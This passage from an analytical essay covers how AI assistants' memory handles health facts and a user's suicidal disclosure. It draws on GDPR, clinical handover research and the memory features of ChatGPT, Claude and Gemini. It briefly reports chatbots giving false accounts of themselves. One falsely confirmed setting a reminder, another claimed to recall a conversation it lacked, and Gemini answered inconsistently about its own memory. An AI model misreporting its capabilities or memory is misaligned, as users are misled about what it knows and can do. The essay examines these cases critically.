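Speaking without a record also has value. People try out views they don't hold, say cruel things about those they love and rehearse confessions they may never make, and a lasting record makes all of this riskier. One of Wohn and colleagues' participants said they might disclose their autism in a temporary chat, to keep control over how it shaped later responses.

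### Whether erasure defeats the duty

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws the consent its use depended on and no other legal ground applies. The right has exceptions, for example when the company needs the data for a legal claim. The regulation also treats health data as especially sensitive and generally forbids its use without explicit consent or another specific justification.

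A company can owe Ruth continuity even though she has the right to order it to forget. The duty is owed to her, so she can release the company from it, just as Scanlon's principle of fidelity lets the person who received a promise release the person who made it. Until she asks for erasure, the company still has the duty. Similarly, nurses have a duty to look after a patient while she is in hospital, even though she has a right to leave.

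If a user asks an assistant to delete its record of her allergy, the assistant no longer has a duty to remember it, but it still has a duty to ask about allergies before it discusses amoxicillin.

Erasure is also often more than a user wants. Article 18 of the same regulation lets people in some situations require a company to keep their data while barring most other uses of it, so the law already separates storing from consulting. Ruth might make any of three requests:

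| Ruth's request | Store | Consult | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't bring up April again" | Yes | Perhaps, for her safety | No |
| "Don't let April affect your answers" | Yes | No | No |
| "Delete what I said in April" | No | No | No |

The first request is the hardest to honour well. The assistant could steer her away from the strong painkillers without saying why. That follows the wording of her request, but what she said in April would still shape the answers she gets, and she couldn't see or dispute its effect, much like the silent omissions in Cahyono's tests. It would be better for the assistant to settle this when she makes the request, by saying, "I won't bring it up. I may still take it into account if you ask about medicines, unless you'd like me to delete it."

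Someone may also ask for deletion because she is in danger and doesn't want to be stopped. A company could refuse and keep the note for her own good. But European law lets a company use health data without consent to save someone's life only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, so the company would probably need another justification. Refusing would also give people another reason not to mention suicide. On balance the company should delete the note, even though this will sometimes remove a protection the user needed. Before it does, the assistant can ask how she is now and tell her that it won't be able to take April into account the next time she asks about medicines.

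## What clinical handover shows about passing on facts

Hospitals had to decide which facts to pass on, and in what form, long before AI assistants existed. Clinicians work in shifts, so several of them look after each patient and none sees the whole stay. At a handover, one clinician gives another both information about the patient and responsibility for the patient's care. The doctor who takes over at night is in much the same position as an assistant starting a new conversation, because she has to act on whatever her colleague thought worth mentioning.

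The clinician taking over has little time to absorb the handover. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes a Vancouver hospital where one doctor covers all the internal medicine patients overnight, usually 100 to 110 people. In *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona (2023) found that spoken handovers on a Brazilian children's ward took an average of 46 seconds per patient. Omissions during handover can be fatal. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) cites figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, showing that miscommunication contributes to two-thirds of the most serious events that hospitals report to it.

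### I-PASS, element by element

Starmer and her colleagues developed I-PASS, a handover format named after the initials of its five elements. The table gives Soares and colleagues' definition of each element, then a version for Ruth at the end of April, just after the assistant offered to check in with her.

| Element | On a ward | For Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, unstable, or a "watcher" who may get worse | "Had thoughts of suicide this month. A little better a week later." |
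| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since, the current assessment and plan | "Allergic to penicillin (said in March). Had told nobody else about the thoughts of suicide." |
| Action list | Tasks, each with an owner and a time | "Assistant to ask how she is when she next writes." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | "If antibiotics come up, check them against the allergy. If strong painkillers come up, ask how she is before advising." |
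| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming clinician sums up, asks questions and restates the tasks | The assistant reads the saved note back to Ruth and asks whether it is right. |

The contingency plans would help Ruth most in May, because they state the trigger in advance, while a search for similar wording may miss the April conversation. Somebody still has to think of the trigger. Nobody in April could have known about her brother's leftover amoxicillin, but antibiotics are the obvious danger for someone allergic to penicillin, and access to dangerous medicines is a standard concern after a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

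Illness severity is the I-PASS element that suits an assistant least. On a ward, another doctor will replace the rating within a day, but Ruth's would stay unchanged until she wrote again. Clinicians also find the middle category, "watcher", hard to apply. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff using a version of I-PASS adapted for orthopaedic surgery rated only 1.6% of patients as watchers. The researchers thought this was probably too few, and noted that no field of medicine formally defines the term.

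On a ward, the incoming doctor can question the outgoing one, but the model that answers Ruth in May can't question the model that wrote the note in April. The earlier model therefore has to check the note with Ruth in April.

### What happened when hospitals adopted it

Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the format with workshops, role-play and feedback from senior staff, and then collected data for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period. Research nurses searched the records for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

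| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (harm due to an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that were not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, and spoken handovers took no longer than before. The rate of unpreventable adverse events barely changed, as one would expect if the improvement came from better handovers rather than healthier patients.

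The study had no control group, and Starmer and colleagues accept that it can't prove cause and effect. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them. Two hospitals started with more than twice the average error rate and improved a great deal. Without them, the overall reduction in errors shrinks from 23% to about 13%. Some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad six months.

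The last row is the most relevant to Ruth. Written handovers included a list of allergies more often than before, but the small drop in medication errors could easily be due to chance. This suggests that writing a fact in the right place won't always stop someone from prescribing the wrong drug. It doesn't show that the allergy lists were useless, because medication errors cover much besides allergies.

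Other hospitals have also found it easier to improve handovers than to show that patients benefit. In Stenquist and colleagues' orthopaedic programme, eight of nine elements appeared more often in written handovers, and the improvement was still there 18 months later. But the researchers found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between about 1,000 patients from before the change and about 1,000 from after it. They may have had too few patients to detect one. Readmissions also depend on many things besides handover, and the team lacked the resources to search for errors as closely as Starmer and colleagues had.

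Tam and colleagues used a better design, a randomised trial. They trained nine ward teams in a structured handover with a different mnemonic, while another nine carried on as usual. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients to the night doctor. Reviewers found medical errors in 4.8% of the patients these teams handed over, against 4.1% for the other teams. Only 20 patients in all had errors, so the training could have done anything from halving the risk of an error to nearly tripling it.

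Structured handovers therefore seem to convey more facts and probably prevent some errors, though how many is uncertain. The evidence on AI memory has a similar gap, because most tests check only whether a fact was stored or appears in the answer, which is like counting the completed boxes on a handover sheet.

### Speech, notes and printed sheets

In *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover*, Pothier, Monteiro and colleagues (2005) had nurses pass information about 12 simulated patients from one person to the next through five handovers. When the nurses relied on speech alone, they had lost all the information after three handovers. When they took notes, 31% remained after all five. When a typed sheet accompanied the spoken handover, they lost very little.

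If each handover with notes lost the same share, each kept about 79% of what it received (0.79 to the fifth power is 0.31). That loss might look acceptable to someone who saw only one handover. The notes did worse than the sheet presumably because every nurse wrote a new version, while the sheet's wording stayed the same. Repeated compaction resembles the notes, and a memory store that keeps the user's own sentence is closer to the sheet.

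This was a small pilot, and it favoured the sheet because simulated patients don't change between handovers. On a real ward, a printout goes out of date as soon as somebody changes a prescription. Still, studies of real handovers found similar benefits. In *Standardised proformas improve patient handover*, an audit of a trauma service, a structured form raised the share of data that doctors passed on in writing from 73% to 93%. A structured format can also help the listener remember. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover*, rescue crews learned a structured way to hand over children to emergency staff. Fifteen minutes after a handover, the receiving doctors recalled an average of 8.9 key facts, compared with 7.6 before the training.

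A handover form can also require too much information. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, investigated why staff had used a written I-PASS tool only 45% of the time and dropped it when the pilot ended. Staff resented completing it for stable patients. One complained that "the information that you need does not jump out at you". Many preferred to send a chat message about the few patients who worried them. A model may have similar trouble picking out a note about a user's penicillin allergy from a long list of notes about their tastes.

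Another problem is that a listener can take an omission to mean there is nothing to report. On Soares and colleagues' ward, training raised the share of handovers with an action list from 31% to 81%, and the share with a contingency plan from 16% to 73%. But doctors mentioned allergies for only 4 of 720 patients before the training and 1 of 549 after it. Soares and colleagues attribute this to the patients having no allergies. That may be true, but when a handover doesn't mention allergies, the listener can't tell whether the patient has none or nobody asked.

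Starmer and colleagues counted a to-do list as present only if it listed tasks or included an explicit note that there were none. An assistant's memory also needs to distinguish "none" from "not recorded". If Ruth's notes contain nothing about allergies, she may have none, the assistant may never have asked, or the system may have lost what she said.

### Believing that the message got through

The person giving a handover is a poor judge of whether it worked. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed junior doctors on both sides of handovers about 72 patients at a Chicago children's service. They asked the outgoing doctors to predict which information their colleagues would list as important, and then asked the colleagues. The most important piece of information about a patient did not get across 60% of the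 time, although the outgoing doctor believed it had. Both sides could look at the written handover during the interviews, and both rated the handovers highly.

An incoming doctor may have heard the fact without realising that it mattered, so the 60% isn't a measure of forgetting. But missing a fact's importance can be as bad for the patient as forgetting it.

How often the doctors got their message across also depended on the kind of information. Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what to expect 69%, but plain facts only 38%. "Don't give her amoxicillin or any other penicillin" might therefore get across more often than "allergic to penicillin", though Chang and colleagues didn't test rewording. But AI agents' summaries tend to keep the task and drop the prohibitions, so the safest note would probably include both the fact and the instruction that follows from it.

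UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* quotes the psychologist Boaz Keysar, one of Chang's co-authors: "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood." Nurses seem to have the same difficulty. An article in HealthManagement (2013) describes a study of 77 nursing handovers in which nurses failed to mention a third of the patients' active medical problems and adequately discussed only a quarter. Their ratings of a handover were related to how positive they felt about the exchange, but not to how well it had covered these problems. Users who feel known by a friendly assistant may similarly take that feeling as evidence that it remembers what they said.

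The usual remedy is reading back, in which the receiver repeats the information so that the speaker can correct it. Few people do this unprompted. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024), 30 doctors in Geneva received a simulated handover of four patients. All asked questions, but only one summarised what she had heard, and only for one patient. When the doctors later handed the patients on to a colleague, they passed on about half of what three senior doctors considered essential, and those with more experience did no better.

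Training doesn't always lead receivers to summarise what they heard. On Soares and colleagues' ward, they did so even less often after learning I-PASS, perhaps because repeating the information felt like a waste of time. In *Critcomms*, a survey of ambulance clinicians in Scotland, 81% said the response to their handovers was mostly a "thank you", while 51% said the receiving team read the information back.

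A thank-you at handover confirms only that somebody was listening, and so does an assistant's "Got it, I'll remember that." Repeating the fact back would be more useful, but only if the assistant reads it from the saved note. In March, Ruth's remark about penicillin was still in the context window, so the model could have repeated it perfectly even if the system had saved nothing but "enjoys camping". If the assistant had shown her the saved note, she could have seen that the allergy was missing.

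### When suicide risk passes between services

Most research on handover concerns two clinicians who meet at the end of a shift. Ruth's case is more like a discharge, where the patient goes home and may not see the next professional for weeks. *Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008), a report for an Australian safety commission, linked poor communication between hospital and community to medical errors and readmissions. It also listed failures to pass on patients' mental health status when they moved between hospitals and residential aged care. Such gaps are particularly dangerous in the first weeks after someone leaves a psychiatric ward, because suicide risk is unusually high then, and the old team has stopped seeing her while the new one may not have started.

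Passing on the facts isn't enough if nobody takes over the responsibility. In *One chance to get it right*, Goldraij, Tripodoro and colleagues (2021) quote a bereaved relative in Argentina who had asked the night doctors for more morphine for a dying husband. The doctors replied that the oncology team was in charge of him and they couldn't reach it. He was in pain until morning. The doctors knew about the pain, so a better note about it would have changed nothing unless it also included what they were allowed to do.

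When a patient is at risk of suicide, the first service can keep in touch until the next one has taken over. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*, studied 1,640 patients at hospitals for American veterans. At some of the hospitals, staff helped each patient write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Staff also telephoned each patient at least twice after the visit to ask about suicidal thoughts, revise the plan and encourage further treatment. Over the next six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of patients who received usual care at other hospitals. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

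The staff in that study passed on much more than a label such as "high risk". The patient went home with her own plan, and a named service had the job of calling her. The assistant's offer to check in with Ruth sounds like one of those calls, but the assistant could check in only if she came back. If Ruth had saved a plan for herself in April, she would still have had it, whatever the assistant lost.

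### Errors that survive by copying

Handover can also preserve too much information. Electronic records let clinicians copy yesterday's note into today's, and they often do. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed more than 100 million notes from one American health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier notes about the same patient.

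Much of this copying is harmless, and it prevents the gradual loss of facts that Pothier and colleagues observed, but it preserves mistakes equally well. A doctor who finds the same statement in twenty notes may take it for twenty separate observations, when one person wrote it and nineteen others copied it without checking.

According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 10% of American patients, for example, report a penicillin allergy, but fewer than 1% of the population turn out to be truly allergic when doctors evaluate them. Someone who had a rash or an upset stomach as a child can carry the label for decades. Doctors then avoid penicillins and may choose a drug that works less well or does more harm to useful bacteria. An assistant should still treat Ruth's allergy as real and advise her against the amoxicillin, but at a calmer moment it should suggest that she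 ask a doctor about testing.

If the speaker passes on a wrong fact, reading it back can't catch the error, because the receiver repeats it accurately and the speaker confirms it. The written record isn't a dependable check either. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015), a study of 200 handovers, found dosage discrepancies in 23% of cases and missing documentation in nearly half of the patients' files.

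Assistants can multiply errors in the same way. Suppose a system records Ruth's insomnia as "has depression". The assistant mentions her depression in a later reply, Ruth doesn't bother to object, and the background process reads that conversation and treats the mention as new evidence. To prevent this, the system has to trace each note to the remark it came from, and count all the notes that come from one remark about sleep as a single piece of evidence.

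### What carries over to assistants

Fixed fields for critical facts should transfer well, because software can require them more consistently than a tired doctor can. A field for allergies could start as "not asked", which would prompt the assistant to ask before it discusses antibiotics. Named open tasks should transfer too, provided that each has a trigger and that something checks for it. Reading back is easy for an assistant, but Ruth might get impatient if it confirmed every remark about tents, so it is worth her time for only a few kinds of fact.

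Other protections on a ward have no real equivalent for an AI assistant. A night doctor who finds a puzzling note can phone the colleague who wrote it and ask what she meant. A model given the note "has had trouble sleeping" can at best search the original conversation, if the system has kept it. The transcript is more exact than a colleague's memory, but a colleague can also mention something important that the doctor didn't ask about. The model will search the transcript only if it has some sign that the note is incomplete.

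The night doctor can also examine the patient. She may notice a rash, a racing pulse or an allergy wristband that contradicts what she heard at six o'clock, so she can sometimes correct a bad handover. An assistant usually has only the user's words, and Ruth's message in May is a calm question about a tooth.

The largest difference is that the receiver of a clinical handover takes on responsibility for the patient. The Australian Medical Association, in a definition that Wong and colleagues adopt, calls handover a "transfer of professional responsibility and accountability". A doctor who accepts a patient at six owes that patient care until morning, and the hospital and regulator can hold the doctor to it. When Ruth opens a new conversation, no professional has accepted her as a patient, and usually none will read what she writes. Even a perfect I-PASS note would go to a model that can't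 be struck off, run by a company whose duties to her are less settled than a hospital's.

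## How assistants tell users what they remember and what they do not

If Ruth knew the assistant had lost her allergy, she could repeat it in a few seconds. A company that can't prevent such gaps can still protect its users by telling them where the gaps are. It could do this when the assistant saves or refuses to save a fact, uses one, or lacks one that the answer depends on, and when the company replaces the memory system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell users much more about what their assistants have kept than about what is missing.

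### What users believe

Many users start with a wrong idea of what an assistant can do, and its replies often don't correct them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, first released in October 2025 and since expanded, looked for such mistakes in 11,429 programming conversations with a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. It found 450 in which the user assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. In eight of these, the user assumed the chatbot remembered an earlier conversation, although it had no memory feature. Eight cases are too few to show how common this belief is, especially since the screening will have missed some.

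When one user explained that their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, the chatbot offered to continue that conversation. When another asked for a reminder in two days, it confirmed that it had set one. Five users made the opposite mistake and tried to wipe the conversation with a command such as "clear". The chatbot once replied "Understood!" and never told any of them that no such command existed.

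Only 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, though the count missed milder corrections. Refusals were most common, at 63%, when users asked for pictures or other output that the chatbot couldn't fake in text, and no user made that mistake in a second conversation. When users expected it to read a web page, which it could pretend to have done, the chatbot refused in 25% of conversations, and 18% of the users repeated the mistake. Some users whose requests visibly failed may have left rather than learned. But if people learn mainly from failures they can see, they will learn little from partial memory, because an answer that ignores a forgotten allergy looks like any other answer.

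Some of the 18 people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* thought that memory ends with the chat, while others thought that their conversations became part of the model's training. Others imagined a process that picks out and summarises important points, which is roughly right. Many said they didn't know how memory worked, and one wasn't sure that it existed. A notice that "memory may be incomplete" would mean different things to these people. Someone who thinks the model has been trained on her words, for example, may not see how it could lose them.

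### What the products tell users

The companies' help pages describe quite different notices and controls:

| Moment | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving or refusing a fact | Users can review a memory summary afterwards | Notices about sensitive topics and about facts it never saves | Users can review a memory summary and its history of changes |
| Using a fact | Sources may appear below the reply | Links to past chats | Gemini tries to explain what it used, and users can ask |
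| Lacking a fact | A general warning that memory omits details | A list of topics it leaves out by default | A default deletion date for old chats |
| Changing the system | Some users can switch between the old and new versions | Users could export the old memory until September 9, 2026 | Google disconnected some apps, and users had to reconnect them |

The companion app Replika has given users a list of remembered facts that they can edit, but such a list helps only if the app uses it.

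### When a fact is saved or refused

Claude's notices about sensitive topics are the most specific. According to Anthropic, Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive, and the user can then choose to let it save such topics. If she does, another notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves one. Claude doesn't save sensitive topics in versions of the mobile app too old to display the notice. This is a good rule because it prevents the company from keeping a sensitive fact without telling the user. Claude never saves some facts, such as a government ID number or immigration status, and it tells users when it can't save one.

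The notice about declining appears only once, however. If Claude showed it to Ruth in February, when she mentioned her religion, then in March Claude would apparently leave out her allergy without telling her. One notice is enough to tell people that a setting exists, and few would want to see the same one every week, but Ruth needs to know about the allergy in particular. Claude could show a short notice whenever it leaves out a risk disclosure, and keep the one-time notice for everything else.

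ChatGPT and Gemini depend more on users checking afterwards. Zaman and Hoque point out that companies often present memory as something users direct, although users request few of the entries. Google began offering a page called Memory summary in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the page sorts Gemini's information about the user into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and lets users correct it or look through past changes. The page was officially for paying adults in the United States, though Keverenge could open it on a free account outside the country.

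The products also treat the same remark differently. Claude leaves health information out of its memory by default, while Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers. If Ruth moved from Gemini to Claude, she could easily expect Claude to remember her allergy because Gemini had.

### When a fact is used

A list of memories can show Ruth what the assistant might use, and a list of sources below a reply can show what it did use. ChatGPT has both, but OpenAI says neither is complete. The memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The sources below a reply can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails, but they "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

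Ruth therefore can't learn much from her allergy being missing from the summary or the sources. If the summary doesn't mention penicillin, ChatGPT may have lost its record of the allergy, or the summary may just have left it out. If she asks about amoxicillin and the allergy isn't among the sources, it could still have influenced the answer. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting this, but the warning would be more useful on the summary itself than on a help page.

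Anthropic makes a stronger commitment by telling users that they can see "exactly what Claude remembers" in their settings, where they can read, edit or delete each topic. Ruth could check her topics and see that her allergy isn't there. The list doesn't cover old chats that Claude might find by searching, but Claude links to those chats when it refers to them. Anthropic doesn't describe similar links for topic files, so Claude might use one in an answer without any visible sign.

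Readable notes also show users what the system has concluded about them. Dash and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT memory that describes the user as relying heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The user might want to dispute that, but she can do so only if she can read it.

Gemini users learn more of this through conversation. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, a page about the feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps, says only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain what it used from them, and that users can ask if it doesn't. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) suggests asking "Did you use any info from past chats". But what a model says about its own memory isn't reliable. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found that Gemini gave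 inconsistent answers when asked what it remembered and didn't always reveal everything. Labels can be wrong too. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older Google help page, warned that Gemini might display its "Your saved info" label by mistake.

Google has also described a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates a personalised reply without the user's information, and says users can turn personalisation off for a whole chat. Comparing two replies is a better check than asking the model to explain itself. If the advice about amoxicillin changes, memory probably made the difference, although replies also vary by chance. If both replies overlook the allergy, Ruth will have no reason to suspect that either is wrong.

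### When a fact is missing

None of the three companies' help pages describes a notice that tells users when an answer depends on a fact the assistant doesn't remember. OpenAI's warning that memory doesn't retain every detail applies equally to a film Ruth liked and a drug that could kill her. Google does specify that it deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, so a chat from this March would disappear in September next year. Ruth could plan around that date, but knowing it wouldn't help if Gemini failed to pick up or retrieve a fact before then.

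General warnings have also worked poorly. The misconceptions study cites research in which novice programmers assumed AI-written code was correct even after being told it might contain bugs. Such a warning gives people no reason to doubt any particular answer, and they soon get used to it.

Taking the warning seriously would be a lot of work. If Ruth has 500 conversations a year and spends 20 seconds of each repeating the most important facts about herself, that takes her nearly three hours. If the assistant instead says "I have no record of allergies; do you have any?" in the 20 conversations that concern medicines, and each answer takes ten seconds, she spends just over three minutes. The assistant also does the harder part, recognising that allergies matter to the question.

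Even a specific admission has drawbacks. Ruth may have to repeat something she has already said, and callers to CareCall, the Korean telephone service, lost patience with that. If the assistant won't save her answer, it will have to ask again next time, so it should tell her, "I won't keep this unless you turn on memory for health topics." Admitting one gap can also suggest that there are no others. Someone who hears that the assistant has no record of Ruth's allergies might conclude that its list of her medicines is complete, so it would be safer for the assistant to ask about both at once.

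The wording should also be accurate about why the information is missing. "You haven't told me about any allergies" is false if Ruth mentioned hers in March, and it could make her doubt her memory. "I have no record" is better, but if the assistant has searched only some of her chats, "I couldn't find a record" is better still.

This approach works worst for what Ruth said in April, since the assistant can't ask everyone with a toothache about suicidal thoughts. It could instead ask whether strong painkillers might be unsafe for her for any reason, which covers other medicines, past addiction and suicidal thoughts without singling any of them out. But she could easily say no, because she may take the question as purely medical or prefer not to talk about April. Specific questions are a good substitute for memory only when the user is likely to know the answer, see why it matters and be willing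 to give it.

### When the memory system changes

When Anthropic replaced Claude's memory in August 2026, it let users export their old notes until September 9, at most 39 days later. This helped only users who noticed a gap, and important facts can go unused for months. If a user needs her assistant to know about an allergy about twice a year, at random times, the chance that she needs it to know within those 39 days is only about one in five. Even then, she might not notice that the answer had ignored the allergy.

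Anthropic had both the old and new notes, so it could have compared them and shown each user what had changed. A message such as "These six items from your old memory are not in the new one" would have been much easier to act on than an invitation to look for missing items. The comparison might have contained mistakes, and some users would have been glad to lose certain items, but users could have chosen which to restore.

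The migration also changed what happens when a user deletes a conversation. In Claude's older system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary. In the new one, Anthropic says, memories made from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them separately. Someone who relied on the old rule could delete a painful chat and wrongly believe that Claude had kept nothing from it. Companies therefore need to announce changes in how memories are deleted as clearly as changes in how they are saved.

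OpenAI lets some users return to the older saved memories, which makes the change of systems gentler, though the two versions may store different information about a user who switches. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it disconnected Workspace and Photos from Gemini for users who had already connected them. This protected their privacy by making them choose again whether to connect the apps, but Google had to explain in its troubleshooting advice why the apps had stopped working together.

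Moving to another company's assistant creates a similar problem. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes how users can ask their old assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini. If the summary mentions that Ruth likes short answers but omits her allergy, she may think she has moved everything that matters. Google also lets users import their full chat history, which is safer because her original remark about the allergy is at least still there to find.

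Exporting facts would not have been enough for the companion-app users who lost their companions' familiar patterns in December 2020. They also missed the way their companions talked, which a list of facts can't restore. A company planning such a change could at least warn users and let them keep the old version for a while.

### Whether notices change understanding

Few experiments have tested whether telling people about an assistant's memory improves their understanding of it. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It asked 146 people about information they had shared with an AI and later wanted it to forget. From 179 such incidents, the researchers drew up 15 categories, including some that ordinary lists of sensitive data omit, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences. They then built FENCE, a system that lets users choose categories once and keeps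 later conversations in those categories out of memory.

Fifteen people did the same task with FENCE and with the usual method of reviewing memories afterwards. They said they understood much better what FENCE would remember and why, and they found it more usable and trustworthy. They preferred setting a rule in advance to dealing with each disclosure separately.

This suggests that people can understand memory better when it follows rules they chose themselves. But Xu and colleagues recruited people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, and people may feel they understand a system yet still predict wrongly what it has kept. FENCE also explains only deliberate omissions. If the system failed to save something the rules allowed, Ruth would be no better informed than before. FENCE also keeps whole conversations out of memory unless the user makes an exception, so a rule about health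 could exclude her camping plans along with her allergy.

Xu and colleagues also cite research in which people thought less of a chatbot when it had memory they couldn't see, and more of it when they could see the memory. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to show users what an assistant has stored. But a display that raises people's opinion of an assistant could also make them trust it too much. In a better test, researchers would give people an assistant with known gaps in its memory, show them a general notice about the gaps, a specific one or none, and count how often people supply the missing fact before acting on the assistant's advice.

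### Safety notes that users can't inspect

Turning ChatGPT's memory off doesn't stop every use of earlier conversations. OpenAI says that limited safety and security uses continue in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the user's personalisation settings. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that even in an "unpersonalized" temporary chat, which ignores memories and custom instructions, ChatGPT may use safety-relevant context. Ruth could turn everything off, ask about the painkillers and still get an answer shaped by what she said in April.

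There are good reasons not to display such notes alongside her taste in films. A partner or parent who looks at her settings could learn something she had told nobody. A bare description of her worst week could distress her if she read it at a bad moment. The notes also cover harm to others, so someone planning to attack his wife could use the display to delete the evidence or work out which remarks to avoid.

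A user can't correct a note she can't read, or tell why the assistant has become more guarded. If ChatGPT refuses to discuss painkillers, the cause could be her question, an accurate note about April or a mistaken one. The memory switch is also misleading on its own, because most people would take "off" to mean that earlier conversations no longer affect its answers. OpenAI's help pages explain the exception, but many users will never open them.

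The arguments for secrecy mostly concern what appears on an open screen and what a dangerous person might learn. They don't justify hiding the fact that notes exist, or refusing someone who talked about her own suicidal thoughts when she asks what the company recorded. American health privacy rules take a similar approach to medical records. To withhold part of a patient's record for safety reasons, a provider needs a licensed professional to judge that, in her particular case, seeing it is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The patient can have another professional review that decision.

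An assistant could follow the same principle. The company could state next to the memory switch that it still uses limited safety notes. It could also show Ruth the notes about her after she confirms her identity, with the date each one expires and a way to correct it. It could withhold the wording of a note about a threat when revealing it might put someone in danger.

### What the law requires

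Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives users rights to find out what a company has kept about them. A company that collects personal data from someone must tell her why, and either how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. She can later ask for a copy, which the company must normally provide within a month. These rights cover more than the memories a product displays, so they probably extend to safety notes, subject to limited exceptions. Google relies on users' consent for Gemini's Memory under European and British law, and users can withdraw that consent at any time.

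Article 16 of the regulation comes closest to addressing partial memory. It lets people have inaccurate data corrected and, depending on what the data is for, incomplete data completed. Ruth could use it to ask a company to add her allergy to a profile that omitted it. But she would first have to notice that the allergy was missing, and the assistant might still not use the information after the company added it.

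The regulation also requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss. If a security failure destroys data and puts people at high risk, the company generally has to tell them. A server failure that wiped Ruth's medical notes might qualify, but a system that left her allergy out of a summary while working as designed almost certainly wouldn't. The regulation's other principles mostly favour forgetting, since they require companies to collect no more data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

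The companion chatbot laws of California and New York address dangers other than partial memory. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Both laws require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Whether the laws cover a general assistant like Ruth's may depend on how it behaves and how people use it.

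Both laws define a companion chatbot partly by continuity. California's definition refers to the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions, and New York's refers to retaining information from earlier ones. But neither law requires a company to show users what its chatbot has retained or tell them what it has lost. A companion app could give every required notice and still let a user believe that it remembers a suicidal crisis it has no record of.

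## Which facts should persist

The law leaves most decisions about what an assistant keeps to the company that runs it, so users who never open the settings get the company's defaults. These defaults vary most from company to company on sensitive subjects such as health.

### The rules in force

By default, Claude excludes race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects, as well as health. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of something a user might opt in to save, so that Claude can consider it when planning a week's meals. One switch covers all these subjects, so to keep her penicillin allergy, Ruth would also have to let Claude save her religion and politics if they came up, and then delete whatever she didn't want. According to Anthropic, if she later turned the switch off, Claude would remove every sensitive item it had saved, including the allergy.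 The facts Claude never saves, even if the user asks, also include criminal history and financial account numbers.

OpenAI's rule is less clear. In September 2026, a help page for *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's yearly recap, still said that the company trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless users explicitly ask it to. OpenAI's main help page about memory makes no such promise and warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if users share it. The warning better fits the evidence from Dash and colleagues, who found information from the categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health and religion, in the saved memories of 54% of their participants. However, they collected their data before OpenAI rebuilt the system in June 2026.

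With memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats, and Google advises users who don't want this to delete the chat or use a temporary one. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper (Venkatachary, 2026), says the model tries not to make proactive assumptions about subjects such as health but will discuss them if asked. It isn't clear how this applies to Ruth's question about amoxicillin, because she hasn't asked about her allergy and Gemini would have to volunteer the warning she needs.

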